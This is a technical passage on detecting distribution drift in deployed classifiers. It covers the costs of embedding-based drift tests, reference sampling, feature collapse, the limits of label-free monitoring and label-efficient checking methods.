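Many classes would be a bigger problem than many images. With 1,000 equally common classes and 75 directions, a window would need 75,000 images to have as many inputs per class as directions. A service that classifies 16,000 images a day would take nearly five days to fill one window. Calibration with 10,000 such windows would use 750 million embeddings, so each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would appear about 15,000 times. An operator would have to use far fewer directions or monitor groups of classes.

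A permutation test needs no calibration in advance. It pools the reference and window samples, splits the pool at random many times, and checks how often a random split gives a distance at least as large as the observed one. The monitor has to repeat this computation for every window during operation.

### Comparing each window with the reference

Once a monitor has stored means and covariances, the compute needed for a comparison no longer depends on the size of the training set. With maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), it still does, because MMD averages the similarities between pairs of embeddings within the reference, within the window and between the two. Storing the roughly 1.6 trillion similarities within the full ImageNet reference would take 6.6 TB. With a reference of 14,000 embeddings and a window of 1,000, the full table of similarities takes 0.9 GB.

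The similarities between reference embeddings never change, so a monitor could compute their average once. The remaining work would grow only in proportion to the size of the reference. But a permutation test moves embeddings between the two groups, so it needs all the individual similarities.

Greco and colleagues timed the detectors on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, using synthetic embeddings. DriftLens took at most 0.2 seconds per window with references of up to 500,000 embeddings and windows of up to 10,000. For the other tests, they set a limit of 30 seconds for a window of 1,000 embeddings with 1,000 dimensions each. To meet it, they capped the reference at about 14,000 embeddings for MMD and 8,500 for the least-squares density difference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises tests were fast enough to run on the full training set.

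These times don't include computing the embeddings, which takes 35 seconds for a window of 5,000 images at 7 milliseconds each. The classifier has to compute them anyway.

Tan and colleagues compared tests under a fixed limit of about 100 million operations, using simulated data with 100 dimensions. The table shows how many inputs per sample each test could use within that limit and how often it missed two kinds of drift: a shift of 0.03 standard deviations in every dimension, and a new correlation of 0.07 between every pair of dimensions.

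| Test | Inputs per sample | Missed mean shifts | Missed correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with 100 permutations | 100 | 96% | 86% |
| MMD in batches | 10,000 | 25% | 3% |
| Nearest-neighbour Kullback–Leibler divergence in batches | 10,000 | 98% | 0% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, one dimension at a time | 87,900 | 0% | 98% |

Comparing 100 pairs of batches of 100 inputs requires a hundredth as many similarities as a single comparison of 10,000 inputs, and the batched method needs no permutations. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found every mean shift partly because it needs little enough computation to run on so much data. With 5,000 inputs, it missed 13% of the mean shifts, and no amount of data would help it find the correlations.

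Nearest-neighbour methods also become slower as the reference grows. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* scores an image by the distance from its embedding to the $k$-th nearest training embedding. Searching all 1.28 million training embeddings raised the time per image from 7.04 to 10.31 milliseconds. The Mahalanobis distance, which needs only stored means and a covariance matrix, took 35.83 milliseconds in the same comparison. Most of that time is probably due to the implementation, because rescaling the embedding with the covariance matrix and then computing its distances to all 1,000 class means takes only about 6 million multiplications, a tiny fraction of what the network needs.

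### Overheads of other detectors

*Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection* (Werner, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 22 papers on unsupervised detectors. Twelve didn't measure the computing resources used, and only one of the others measured memory.

Werner and colleagues compared ways of deciding when to retrain a classifier of forest types. Retraining after alarms from the incremental Kolmogorov–Smirnov test took slightly more time and memory than retraining every 5,000 inputs, but it used only half the labels. Another detector, STUDD, trains a second model to imitate the classifier and signals drift when the quality of the imitation changes. STUDD was by far the slowest method but used only 3% of the labels. A slow detector can cost less overall if labels are expensive.

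*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) also found that training a model inside the detector was slow. On one dataset of wireless signals, two detectors that partially train a model took 13.3 and 18.5 seconds, while five classical methods took 4 to 5.4 seconds. The paper argues that the longer times are acceptable because gradual drift takes hours or months.

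### Using a small reference sample

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to use fewer training images. A random 1% of ImageNet is 12,800 images, which the network can process in 90 seconds. In the nearest-neighbour experiment, searching this sample added no measurable time, and detection was about as good as with the full training set. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the detector wrongly accepted 54.3% of unfamiliar images using the sample and 54.7% using the full set. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) also found, for anomalies in road scenes, that several sampling methods worked well once the sample contained enough embeddings.

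A smaller reference adds sampling error. If a number in the embedding has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between the means of $m$ reference inputs and $n$ new inputs has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac1m+\frac1n}.$$

For a window of 1,000, using 12,800 images instead of the full training set raises this error by only 4%, because most of the noise comes from the window. By the same formula, the caps that Greco and colleagues set for the rival tests raised it by about 4% and 6%, so the caps probably reduced those tests' accuracy only slightly.

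A reference sample smaller than the window is riskier, because every comparison repeats the same sampling error. The mean of 100 reference inputs is typically off by $0.1\sigma$, while the standard error of the mean of a 1,000-input window is $0.03\sigma$. If a monitor treats the reference mean as exact, a typical window will deviate from it by about three standard errors even without drift.

Per-class statistics require a larger sample than overall statistics. A 1% sample of ImageNet has about 13 images per class. If the 2,048 numbers in each embedding are independent with variance 1, the mean of 13 embeddings is typically 12.6 units from the true class mean, compared with 1.3 units for the mean of all 1,280 images in the class. A monitor that compares individual classes therefore needs a sample that grows with the number of classes.

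### Random features and sketches

MMD can also work without a stored set of embeddings. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun (2025), in *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features*, use a standard approximation that draws $r$ random vectors $\omega_j$ and converts each embedding into

$$z(e)=\frac{1}{\sqrt r}\left(\sin\omega_1^{\top}e,\ \cos\omega_1^{\top}e,\ \dots,\ \sin\omega_r^{\top}e,\ \cos\omega_r^{\top}e\right).$$

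The dot product of two such vectors approximates the similarity of the two embeddings, so MMD is approximately the distance between the average $z$ of the reference and that of the window. With $r=1{,}000$, the reference shrinks to 2,000 numbers, or 8 KB, however large the training set is. The random vectors take another 8.2 MB. Such a monitor would not need the cap of 14,000 embeddings, but it would still need calibrated thresholds.

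A quantile sketch summarises the distribution of a single number. The KLL sketch, named after Karnin, Lang and Liberty, collects values in a small buffer. When the buffer is full, it sorts them, randomly discards either the odd or the even positions, doubles the weight of the rest and passes them to the next buffer. For a chosen $\varepsilon$, it estimates the share of past values below any given point with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, with high probability. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic computed from the sketch is off by at most 0.01. This error is tolerable for a window of 1,000 values tested at the 0.001 significance level, where the alarm threshold is 0.062. The embedding needs one sketch per dimension, and the sketches do not record correlations between dimensions.

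Bruin compared sketches with incremental principal component analysis on a million synthetic inputs of 100 numbers each. The sketches took about 0.6 seconds and 4.1 MB, while incremental principal component analysis took 1.1 to 1.2 seconds and 11.5 to 15.4 MB. Both are fast enough and use little enough memory for most purposes. However, the measured memory for the sketches stayed at 4.08 MB when their size parameter rose from 8 to 200, so the measurement probably didn't include the sketches themselves.

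Bruin also tested how much various distances changed when he shuffled the words in texts. Distances between embedding vectors changed only about a third as much after he reduced the vectors to principal components, and hardly at all when he computed them from sketches. Distances between distributions changed more when computed from sketches than from histograms. Bruin writes in the introduction to his thesis that sketches preserve 75 to 90% of the sensitivity of full vectors, which doesn't fit these results. As with the cluster histograms, a smaller change doesn't necessarily mean worse detection.

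Statistics that use less memory can give earlier warnings. Bruin monitored a recommendation model on eight years of Amazon fashion reviews. Distances between vectors added 0.02 MB of memory per batch, compared with 0.85 MB for distances between distributions. On average, the vector distances passed a warning level of 0.25 about 87 days before the model's performance began to fall, while the distribution distances passed it 34 days after the fall began. The vector distances were also noisier and gave more false alarms. This comparison depends on using the same warning level for both, and a lower level for the distribution distances would have given earlier warnings.

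### Monitors that store no training reference

Some detectors compare recent data only with earlier data from the same stream. *NEWMA* (Keriven, Garreau and Poli, 2018) keeps two moving averages of random features. One forgets old data faster than the other, so they diverge when the stream changes. The method stores only two vectors, but both averages follow a slow drift, which limits the gap between them. For example, if the averages give each new input weights of 5% and 1%, and a feature rises by a constant amount per input, the gap settles at 80 times that amount, however far the feature eventually moves.

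Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun's method summarizes all inputs since the last alarm in blocks whose sizes are powers of two, and merges blocks of equal size as data arrive. For 1.28 million inputs, it needs about 20 blocks, which take up 160 KB with 1,000 random vectors. After each input, it compares the data before and after every block boundary. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection* (2022) describes a similar structure that keeps a sample of inputs in each block, which makes its estimates slightly less accurate.

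Keeping the older blocks makes slow drift easier to detect. If a feature has risen steadily since monitoring began, its average over the newer half of the stream exceeds its average over the older half by half the total rise. However, neither method shows whether the stream already differed from the training data on the first day.

### How a self-updating reference absorbs slow drift

Many monitors start with a fixed reference but update it with every input they classify as normal. Castellani and colleagues do this in both of their detectors, and Bruin's framework includes it as an option. Updating lets the monitor adapt to harmless changes and saves the operator from recomputing the reference, but it also lets harmful drift become part of the reference if the drift is slow enough.

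Suppose the typical distance to the nearest centroid is 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the monitor flags inputs more than 0.164 above the reference mean. The reference mean moves 5% of the way toward each new distance. If the typical distance then rises by 0.0001 per input, the gap between the new distances and the reference mean settles at $0.0001/0.05=0.002$, ignoring random variation, which is well below the 0.164 threshold. After 10,000 inputs, the typical distance has reached 1.50, ten standard deviations above where it started, and the monitor has flagged nothing. With a fixed reference, it would have started flagging typical inputs after about 1,640. The drift would have to be about 80 times faster for the self-updating monitor to flag it.

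A monitor can avoid this by keeping a copy of the original reference and checking how far the updated one has moved from it. Luys and Verbeke's monitor for small devices does this with its centroids. In the ImageNet example, a copy of the mean takes up 8 KB.

### After retraining, or without the training data

Retraining the classifier changes the embedding, even if accuracy stays the same. For example, suppose the new network swaps the first two numbers of the embedding and the last layer swaps the matching weights. Every prediction stays the same, but the stored mean no longer describes normal data. Saved embeddings also become useless, so the operator needs to keep the original inputs. Greco and colleagues rerun the whole preparation of DriftLens after each update of the classifier. If only the last layer changes, the overall mean and covariance remain valid, but statistics grouped by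 predicted class may not.

The computation needed for reference statistics matters most when model updates are small and frequent. Fine-tuning on 10,000 new images for ten epochs takes as much computation as about 300,000 forward passes. Recomputing the reference from all 1.28 million training images would take about four times as much computation as the update, and using a 1% sample would take about 4% as much.

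Sometimes the training data are unavailable because they are confidential or the operator downloaded a finished model. Greco and colleagues assume access to historical data, but they also suggest using windows from the stream if experts have checked that these contain no drift. It is better for whoever trained the classifier to publish the reference statistics with it, along with thresholds or enough held-out embeddings to calibrate them. Without these, the operator can detect only changes that happen after monitoring begins.

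The 2021 objection therefore matters little for averages, class means or a shared covariance matrix. Werner and colleagues leave the initial phase out of their complexity analysis because a detector processes far more data afterwards. A service that classifies 16,000 images a day takes 80 days to process as many images as ImageNet contains. A full pass over a billion training images would take one machine about 81 days, but a random sample would usually be enough. The objection is still serious for tests that compare every pair of embeddings, and for statistics on thousands of classes with few examples each.

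## Which harmful changes can an embedding monitor not see?

An embedding monitor cannot detect every loss of accuracy, even with perfect reference statistics. It misses changes that alter the correct labels but not the inputs, and changes to the inputs that the encoder discards.

### When only the correct answers change

Suppose fraud makes up 1% of a bank's transactions, and the bank's classifier catches 90% of it. The bank then expands its definition of fraud to include transfers that customers were tricked into making. These transfers have always made up 0.5% of transactions, and the classifier labels them all as legitimate. The mix of transactions stays the same, so the distribution of embeddings does too. But fraud now makes up 1.5% of transactions, and the classifier catches only 60% of it.

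No label-free monitor can detect a change that leaves the input distribution $P(x)$ the same. Such a monitor uses only a window of inputs to determine whether to raise an alarm, so the probability of an alarm depends only on $P(x)$. This is also true of monitors that use statistics computed from the embedding, because the embedding is a function of the input. The detection rate for such a change therefore equals the false-alarm rate, however large the window.

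*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on models that rank shares, states the argument in terms of total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. For any alarm rule,

$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(\text{old windows},\text{new windows}).$$

The right side of the bound is zero if only $P(y|x)$ changes. The bound also limits how often a monitor can detect small changes in the inputs. If the total variation is 0.05, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% detects the drift at most 6% of the time.

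Solozobov (2026) checked this in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, using 1.37 million loans from 2008 to 2018. He trained a logistic regression on the 2008 loans and monitored it with four label-free measures: the distributions of input features, scores and confidence, and the entropy of the predictions. He then flipped the labels of 3% of loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013 onward. The flips did not change any of the four measures in any of the ten years. The proof guarantees this result, so the experiment mainly confirms that no label information leaked into the monitor.

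Real drift often comes with a change in the inputs, a combination Tan and colleagues call mixture drift. A label-free monitor can detect the input change, but its alarm reflects nothing else. When Solozobov added noise to three features, all measures had the same values whether or not he also flipped up to 20% of the labels. The monitor was little help in this case anyway, because all four measures had exceeded their alarm thresholds by 2012 without any artificial drift, so later damage couldn't raise the alarm level further.

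Solozobov suggests watching for disagreement between several models. But if the models are fixed, their disagreement depends only on the inputs, so the proof applies to it too. Disagreement can reveal real drift only if at least one model has learned from new labels.

### New inputs inside an old cluster

In the bank example, the inputs contained no sign of the change. An embedding monitor can also miss a change that is plain in the inputs because of feature collapse, where the encoder gives clearly different inputs nearly the same embedding.

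*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a mouse. In the earlier layers, the mouse is still far from the cats. By the last hidden layer the difference is almost gone, so the network labels the mouse "cat" and its distance to the nearest centroid looks normal. Such inputs raise the share of predicted cats, but an increase in real cats would do the same.

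In neural collapse, the embeddings of each class's training images move close together. In feature collapse, inputs that the network was not trained on are also embedded close to those images. For example, if the training data contained cats but no mice, the training loss did not require the encoder to keep the features that distinguish the two, so a mouse can be embedded among the cats.

The problem is worse when all training data come from one source. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, studied classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. All slides share the look of a slide, so this look carries no information about the class and the network tends to discard it. To measure the effect, they used the effective rank of the embeddings. If $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, it is

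$$r_{\mathrm{eff}}=\exp\left(-\sum_i\hat\lambda_i\log\hat\lambda_i\right),$$

which equals $k$ if the variance is spread evenly over $k$ directions. The embeddings had 2,048 numbers, but on six of the eight datasets their effective rank was only 0.86 to 1.15 times the number of classes. The exceptions were photographs of rocks and of rubbish, whose classes contain very varied images.

A short calculation shows why distances then fail. Each embedding is the sum of a part along the main class directions and a part perpendicular to them. If the perpendicular part has an average squared length of at most $\tau^2$ for both old and new inputs, ignoring it changes the squared distance between two embeddings by at most $4\tau^2$ on average. So when $\tau^2$ is small, new images that look normal along the class directions also have nearly normal distances.

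The signal is usually present but weak. In 38 of 40 splits of the data, unfamiliar images had a larger orthogonal component than normal images. But if normal embeddings are 1 unit from their centroid, an extra orthogonal displacement of 0.1 raises the distance only to 1.005. The Mahalanobis distance could magnify this displacement, but shrinkage limits the effect.

Feature collapse may also partly explain why DriftXpert found so few outliers in the dataset where its classifier missed almost every attack.

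### Keeping embeddings sensitive to distance

Yang and colleagues propose a change to training that uses a "teacher", the image network DINOv2, to compute an embedding of each training image. The method removes the directions that separate the classes from this embedding and trains the classifier's encoder to predict what remains, in addition to its normal task. The operator discards the teacher after training.

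The researchers set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of normal images and measured the share of images from other domains that it wrongly accepted. With a ResNet-50, the new training lowered this share by an average of 11.6 percentage points for the Mahalanobis distance and 12.9 points for the distance to the nearest neighbours. Classification accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

Using the teacher's embedding alone would not be enough, because it wrongly accepted 81.2% of images from unfamiliar classes within the same domain, though only 1.1% of images from other domains. Training a pretrained DINOv2 on one kind of image does not solve the problem either, since the effective rank falls again during training.

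In these tests, a detector scores best by rejecting every image from another domain. The tests do not measure how often the new embedding would cause an alarm when a hospital buys a different scanner and the classifier remains accurate. Restoring the sensitivity that training removed probably also restores some false alarms.

An older approach limits how much the encoder $h$ can shrink or stretch distances:

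$$L_1\,d(x,x')\le\|h(x)-h(x')\|\le L_2\,d(x,x').$$

A positive $L_1$ rules out feature collapse. A finite $L_2$ prevents the opposite problem, in which a tiny change in the input moves the embedding a long way. The usual method is spectral normalisation, which limits the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector. It suits residual networks, whose blocks add a correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) gives the bound. If each correction changes by at most $\alpha<1$ times the change in its input, then $m$ blocks together satisfy

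$$L_1=(1-\alpha)^m,\qquad L_2=(1+\alpha)^m.$$

For ten blocks and $\alpha=0.1$, distances can shrink to 35% or grow to 259% of their original size. For $\alpha=0.5$, they can shrink to 0.1%, so the guarantee has little practical value. No continuous encoder that reduces 150,528 pixel values to 512 numbers can satisfy the lower bound for all possible images. At best, it can satisfy the bound for the kinds of variation that occur in real photographs.

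*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) compares ways to enforce the two bounds. Penalising large or small gradients is easy but does not guarantee the bounds, while reversible networks guarantee them but need much more memory and are hard to train. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) considers spectral normalisation the best compromise between stability and computation. But the normalisation has to cover the encoder. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) applies it only to the final layers and notes that this limits stretching in those layers but does not preserve distances across the whole network.

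Training methods meant to help detect unfamiliar inputs can cause collapse. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) finds two forms of collapse in networks trained with LogitNorm, a loss that normalises the length of the class-score vector, and proposes a corrected loss.

Jimenez and Katzfuss avoid retraining by using the output of an earlier layer. For each layer, they compute how much of the total variance lies within classes and how accurately the nearest class mean classifies images. They choose the most accurate layer where at least 20% of the variance is still within classes, compress its output and fit a probabilistic model to it. This method detected unfamiliar inputs as well as or better than methods that require retraining. It also worked with VGG16, which has no residual blocks. But an earlier layer also keeps more irrelevant variation,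 which is the same drawback the teacher has.

### Alarms when only the mix of classes changes

A monitor can also flag a harmless change. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. One common cause of such false alarms is a change in the mix of classes, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs.

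A monitor can partly correct for a change in class shares without labels for the new data. A method by Lipton, Wang and Smola, cited by Lamaakal and colleagues, estimates the new shares from the classifier's predictions. Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of cats and 90% of dogs, and now labels 74% of images "cat". If $q$ is the true share of cats, then $0.9q+0.1(1-q)=0.74$, so $q=0.8$. The monitor can then reweight its reference data to 80% cats before the comparison. This assumes that cats and dogs look the same as before. If the extra "cats" are really mice whose embeddings have collapsed onto those of cats, the correction treats them as cats and the monitor misses them.

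With labels, one can test the inputs of each class separately, because a change in class shares does not alter the distribution within a class. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends this when each class has enough labels. Otherwise, it suggests first testing whether class shares have changed and, if they have not, testing inputs and labels jointly. Neither procedure isolates real drift, because a new camera, for example, also changes how the images of each class look.

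### Why labels do not fully solve the problem

The bank could discover its loss by labelling transactions and counting the missed fraud. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* that it is much harder to decide in general whether $P(y|x)$ has changed. They call a detector universal if, given enough data, it raises correct alarms with high probability for any distributions.

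A change in $P(x)$ means that the inputs depend statistically on time. Some independence tests work for any distribution, so a universal detector of changes in $P(x)$ exists. The same holds for changes in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, if the detector receives the labels. Real drift means that the label depends on time even given the input. Detecting it requires a test of conditional independence, and Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that no such test is useful for all distributions. Therefore, no universal detector of real drift can exist, even with a label for every input.

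Continuous inputs almost never repeat exactly, so it is hard to tell whether the correct label for a given input has changed. Suppose a machine was safe at 80.1 °C last month and unsafe at 80.2 °C this month. The safe limit may have changed, or it may always have been between the two temperatures. More data can narrow the gap, but a fixed limit could still lie within it. A test can work if we assume, for example, that all variables are normally distributed.

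Detectors usually track a model's loss, meaning its average error, but the loss can stay constant during real drift. For example, suppose a model must give the same answer for every input. Four equally common inputs have the labels yes, yes, yes and no, and later the last two labels swap. The best answer is "yes" before and after the swap, with an error of 25% both times.

Hinder and colleagues proved that every class of models with limited flexibility has this weakness. They measure flexibility by the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. For any set of more than $4(d+1)$ inputs, some real drift leaves both the best model and its loss unchanged. For straight-line boundaries in a plane, $d=3$, so this applies to any set of more than 16 inputs. They also proved that virtual drift alone can change the best model on some sets of at most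 $d+1$ inputs.

The loss can also rise even when no better model exists. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of clear photographs and 30% of blurred ones, and no classifier could do better. If the share of blurred photographs rises from 50% to 80%, the overall error rate rises from 17.5% to 25%. This drift is harmful and an operator should know about it, but retraining would not help.

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* that the old model's loss rises if and only if retraining would help, provided that the lowest achievable loss stays constant and the training method finds the best model given enough data.

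They also proved that the effect of virtual drift depends on the type of model. For nearest neighbours, decision trees and radial basis function networks, a single model can always fit both the old and the new data, but for support vector machines and linear regression this may be impossible. In their example, the label is positive if $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign. At first all inputs have a negative $x_1$, so the label is positive below the line $x_2=0$. Later all inputs have a positive $x_1$, so the label is positive above that line. The labelling rule never changed, but a linear model has to reverse its predictions to fit the new data.

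Virtual drift can still harm a decision tree. A tree trained on the greenhouse's summer readings would be wrong in winter. But by the theorem, a tree could represent both temperature limits, so the operator can add winter data without deleting the summer data. In experiments with eight types of model on eleven datasets, virtual drift lowered accuracy in almost every case. Adding old data to the new training data helped decision trees and nearest neighbours most, and did not help linear models or naive Bayes. A network with only its last layer retrained will probably behave like a linear model.

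Hinder and colleagues also tested detectors on streams with one change in both inputs and labels and four changes in inputs alone. On electricity-price data, the Drift Detection Method with a nearest-neighbour classifier averaged 5.4 alarms in the parts of the stream without drift. ShapeDD, which does not use a model's loss, averaged 0.2. It detected the change in labels in 72% of runs, but only because the inputs changed at the same time, and it also detected about half of the four input-only changes. The researchers recommend using a detector like ShapeDD to find candidate change points and then checking them with a test that uses labels.

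An alarm is weak evidence of drift. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that it shows only that the data look different when divided in a particular way. Higher accuracy after retraining does not prove drift either, since more training data can improve accuracy even when there is no drift. Someone who chooses the data can also deliberately make changes that window comparisons miss.

### Using a few labels

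An operator can detect a fall in accuracy by labeling a random sample of inputs, without knowing which distribution changed. Suppose a classifier is normally 90% accurate. If the operator labels 100 random inputs and raises an alarm at 16 or more errors, this detects a fall to 80% accuracy 87% of the time, with false alarms 4% of the time. Detecting errors on rare classes takes more labels. In the bank example, missed fraud rises from 0.1% to 0.6% of transactions. With 1,000 random labels and an alarm at four or more missed cases, the bank would detect this rise 85% of the time, with false alarms 2% of the time.

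Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, try to use fewer labels. Their method, CDSeer, which they developed with the telecommunications company Ericsson, works as follows:

1. Cluster the latest 1,000 inputs by their raw features.
2. Ask an expert to label one input from each cluster, or about ten in total.
3. Spread the 15 newest labels to the other inputs according to their similarity.
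4. Train a second classifier, the inspector, on the result.
5. Raise an alarm if the inspector and the deployed classifier start to disagree more often.

(The printed algorithm counts agreement as an error. The equation in the text has it the right way round.)

In three of the datasets, only the relation between inputs and labels changed, so a label-free monitor could not have detected the drift. The table compares CDSeer with the Page–Hinkley test, which tracks the true error rate, and with ECHO, which requests labels for inputs that its ensemble of models classifies with low confidence. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of drifts found.

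| Data | Method | Precision | Recall | Inputs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson routers | Page–Hinkley | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| | ECHO | 14.3% | 100% | 48.1% |
| | CDSeer | 71.4% | 100% | 0.6% |
| SEA (synthetic) | Page–Hinkley | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | ECHO | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| | CDSeer | 61.5% | 80% | 0.6% |
| Sine (synthetic) | Page–Hinkley | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| | ECHO | 100% | 50% | 0.03% |
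| | CDSeer | 48.1% | 80% | 0.6% |

Each dataset had only two drifts, so these percentages are rough. On the router data, CDSeer required labels 80 times in a month and ECHO 22,459 times. CDSeer also worked with two neural networks. It found the drift in a clothing classifier in every run, with 62.5% precision, and had 80% precision and recall for a film-review classifier. Both classifiers needed labels for about 1% of inputs.

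CDSeer assumes that inputs in the same cluster have the same label, so it can easily miss small changes. A window of 1,000 transactions contains about five of the bank's newly fraudulent transfers, but CDSeer's default clustering requires at least ten neighbouring inputs to start a cluster, so the expert would probably never see one of these transfers. Clustering the embeddings instead of the raw features would not solve this, and feature collapse could make it worse.

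Another way to use fewer labels is to request them only after an alarm that needs none. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) tracks the classifier's average uncertainty. After an alarm, it requests labels for inputs from before and after the suspected change, trains a classifier on each set and tests it on the other. It confirms the drift if the errors are much larger than for randomly shuffled data. On seven synthetic datasets, this required labels for 13 to 35% of inputs.

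This reduces false alarms but cannot find drift that the first test misses. In an eighth dataset, 4CR, $P(x)$ stayed the same while the labels changed. The method requested no labels and missed the drift, which three detectors with access to all labels found reliably. An operator therefore needs some labels even when there is no alarm.

### Getting more from each label

Labels reveal more than whether a prediction was right. For an input with embedding $e$ and label $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the last layer's weights for class $c$ is

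$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w_c}=(p_c-\mathbf 1[y=c])\,e,$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ and $\mathbf 1[y=c]$ is 1 if the label is $c$ and 0 otherwise. After training without a penalty on the weights, these gradients average about zero. If they later average something else, the predicted probabilities no longer fit the labels.

Suppose two equally large groups of borrowers have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a classifier correctly gives them repayment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. It predicts "repays" for everyone and is wrong 20% of the time. If the groups' true probabilities then swap, the error rate stays at 20%, but the average gradient for the class "repays" changes from (0, 0) to (0.1, −0.1). A lender that sets interest rates from the classifier's probabilities now charges both groups the wrong rate.

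Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, build on a method by Zhang and Apley that monitors such gradients. They argue that a single error rate can hide changes in individual outputs and be slow to reveal gradual drift. After an alarm, their system retrains a small set of additional weights and uses the new model only if a statistical test confirms that it predicts better. They tested this on simulated physical systems, including a metal-printing process, where the model predicts continuous quantities and measurements keep arriving, so the results are little evidence about classifiers with scarce labels. The last-layer gradient contains the embedding, so it also cannot distinguish inputs whose embeddings have collapsed together.

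### Spending a limited budget of checks

Lamaakal and colleagues combine label-free monitors with a controller that decides when to request labels and what to do next. The controller requests labels for a random sample of recent inputs and uses them to compute an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is below a limit (20% in the experiments), the classifier keeps running. Otherwise, the controller passes inputs to a person and prepares to retrain the classifier or restore an earlier version.

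Such a bound needs many labels. For a single check at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds 12 percentage points to the error rate measured on 100 labels, so the sample may contain at most seven errors. The controller's bound holds at all times simultaneously with 95% probability, so it has to be more conservative.

The table shows the number of safety violations, with the total cost in brackets. A label costs 0.05 units and retraining costs 12.

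| Stream | Alarms only | Constant adaptation | Controller without the bound | Controller with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from several hospitals | 46 (3.2) | 3 (58.0) | 7 (18.7) | 0 (24.6) |
| Photographs, sketches and other image styles | 63 (4.1) | 6 (64.0) | 11 (22.5) | 1 (29.8) |
| CIFAR images with artificial drift | 52 (2.6) | 4 (52.0) | 8 (16.8) | 0 (21.2) |

The artificial drift included a gradual change in how labels related to images. Alarms alone had a low cost because nobody acted on them, so the first column mostly shows what happens without a response. The last two columns are a more informative comparison, with the added bound preventing nearly all remaining violations and raising the cost by about 30%.

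The guarantee requires a uniform random sample from the whole window. In the experiments, labels arrived 50 steps late, so the newest 50 inputs were always unlabeled. Computing the bound therefore requires either waiting for their labels or leaving these inputs out, and a sudden drift can do damage in the meantime.

Unlike the second test of Yu and colleagues, the bound does not depend on an earlier alarm. If the bank's definition of fraud changes and no label-free monitor raises an alarm, the controller still has to collect enough labels to show that the error rate is acceptable, or hand the transactions to a person. But it would need a separate limit for missed fraud, because the change raises the overall error rate by only half a percentage point.
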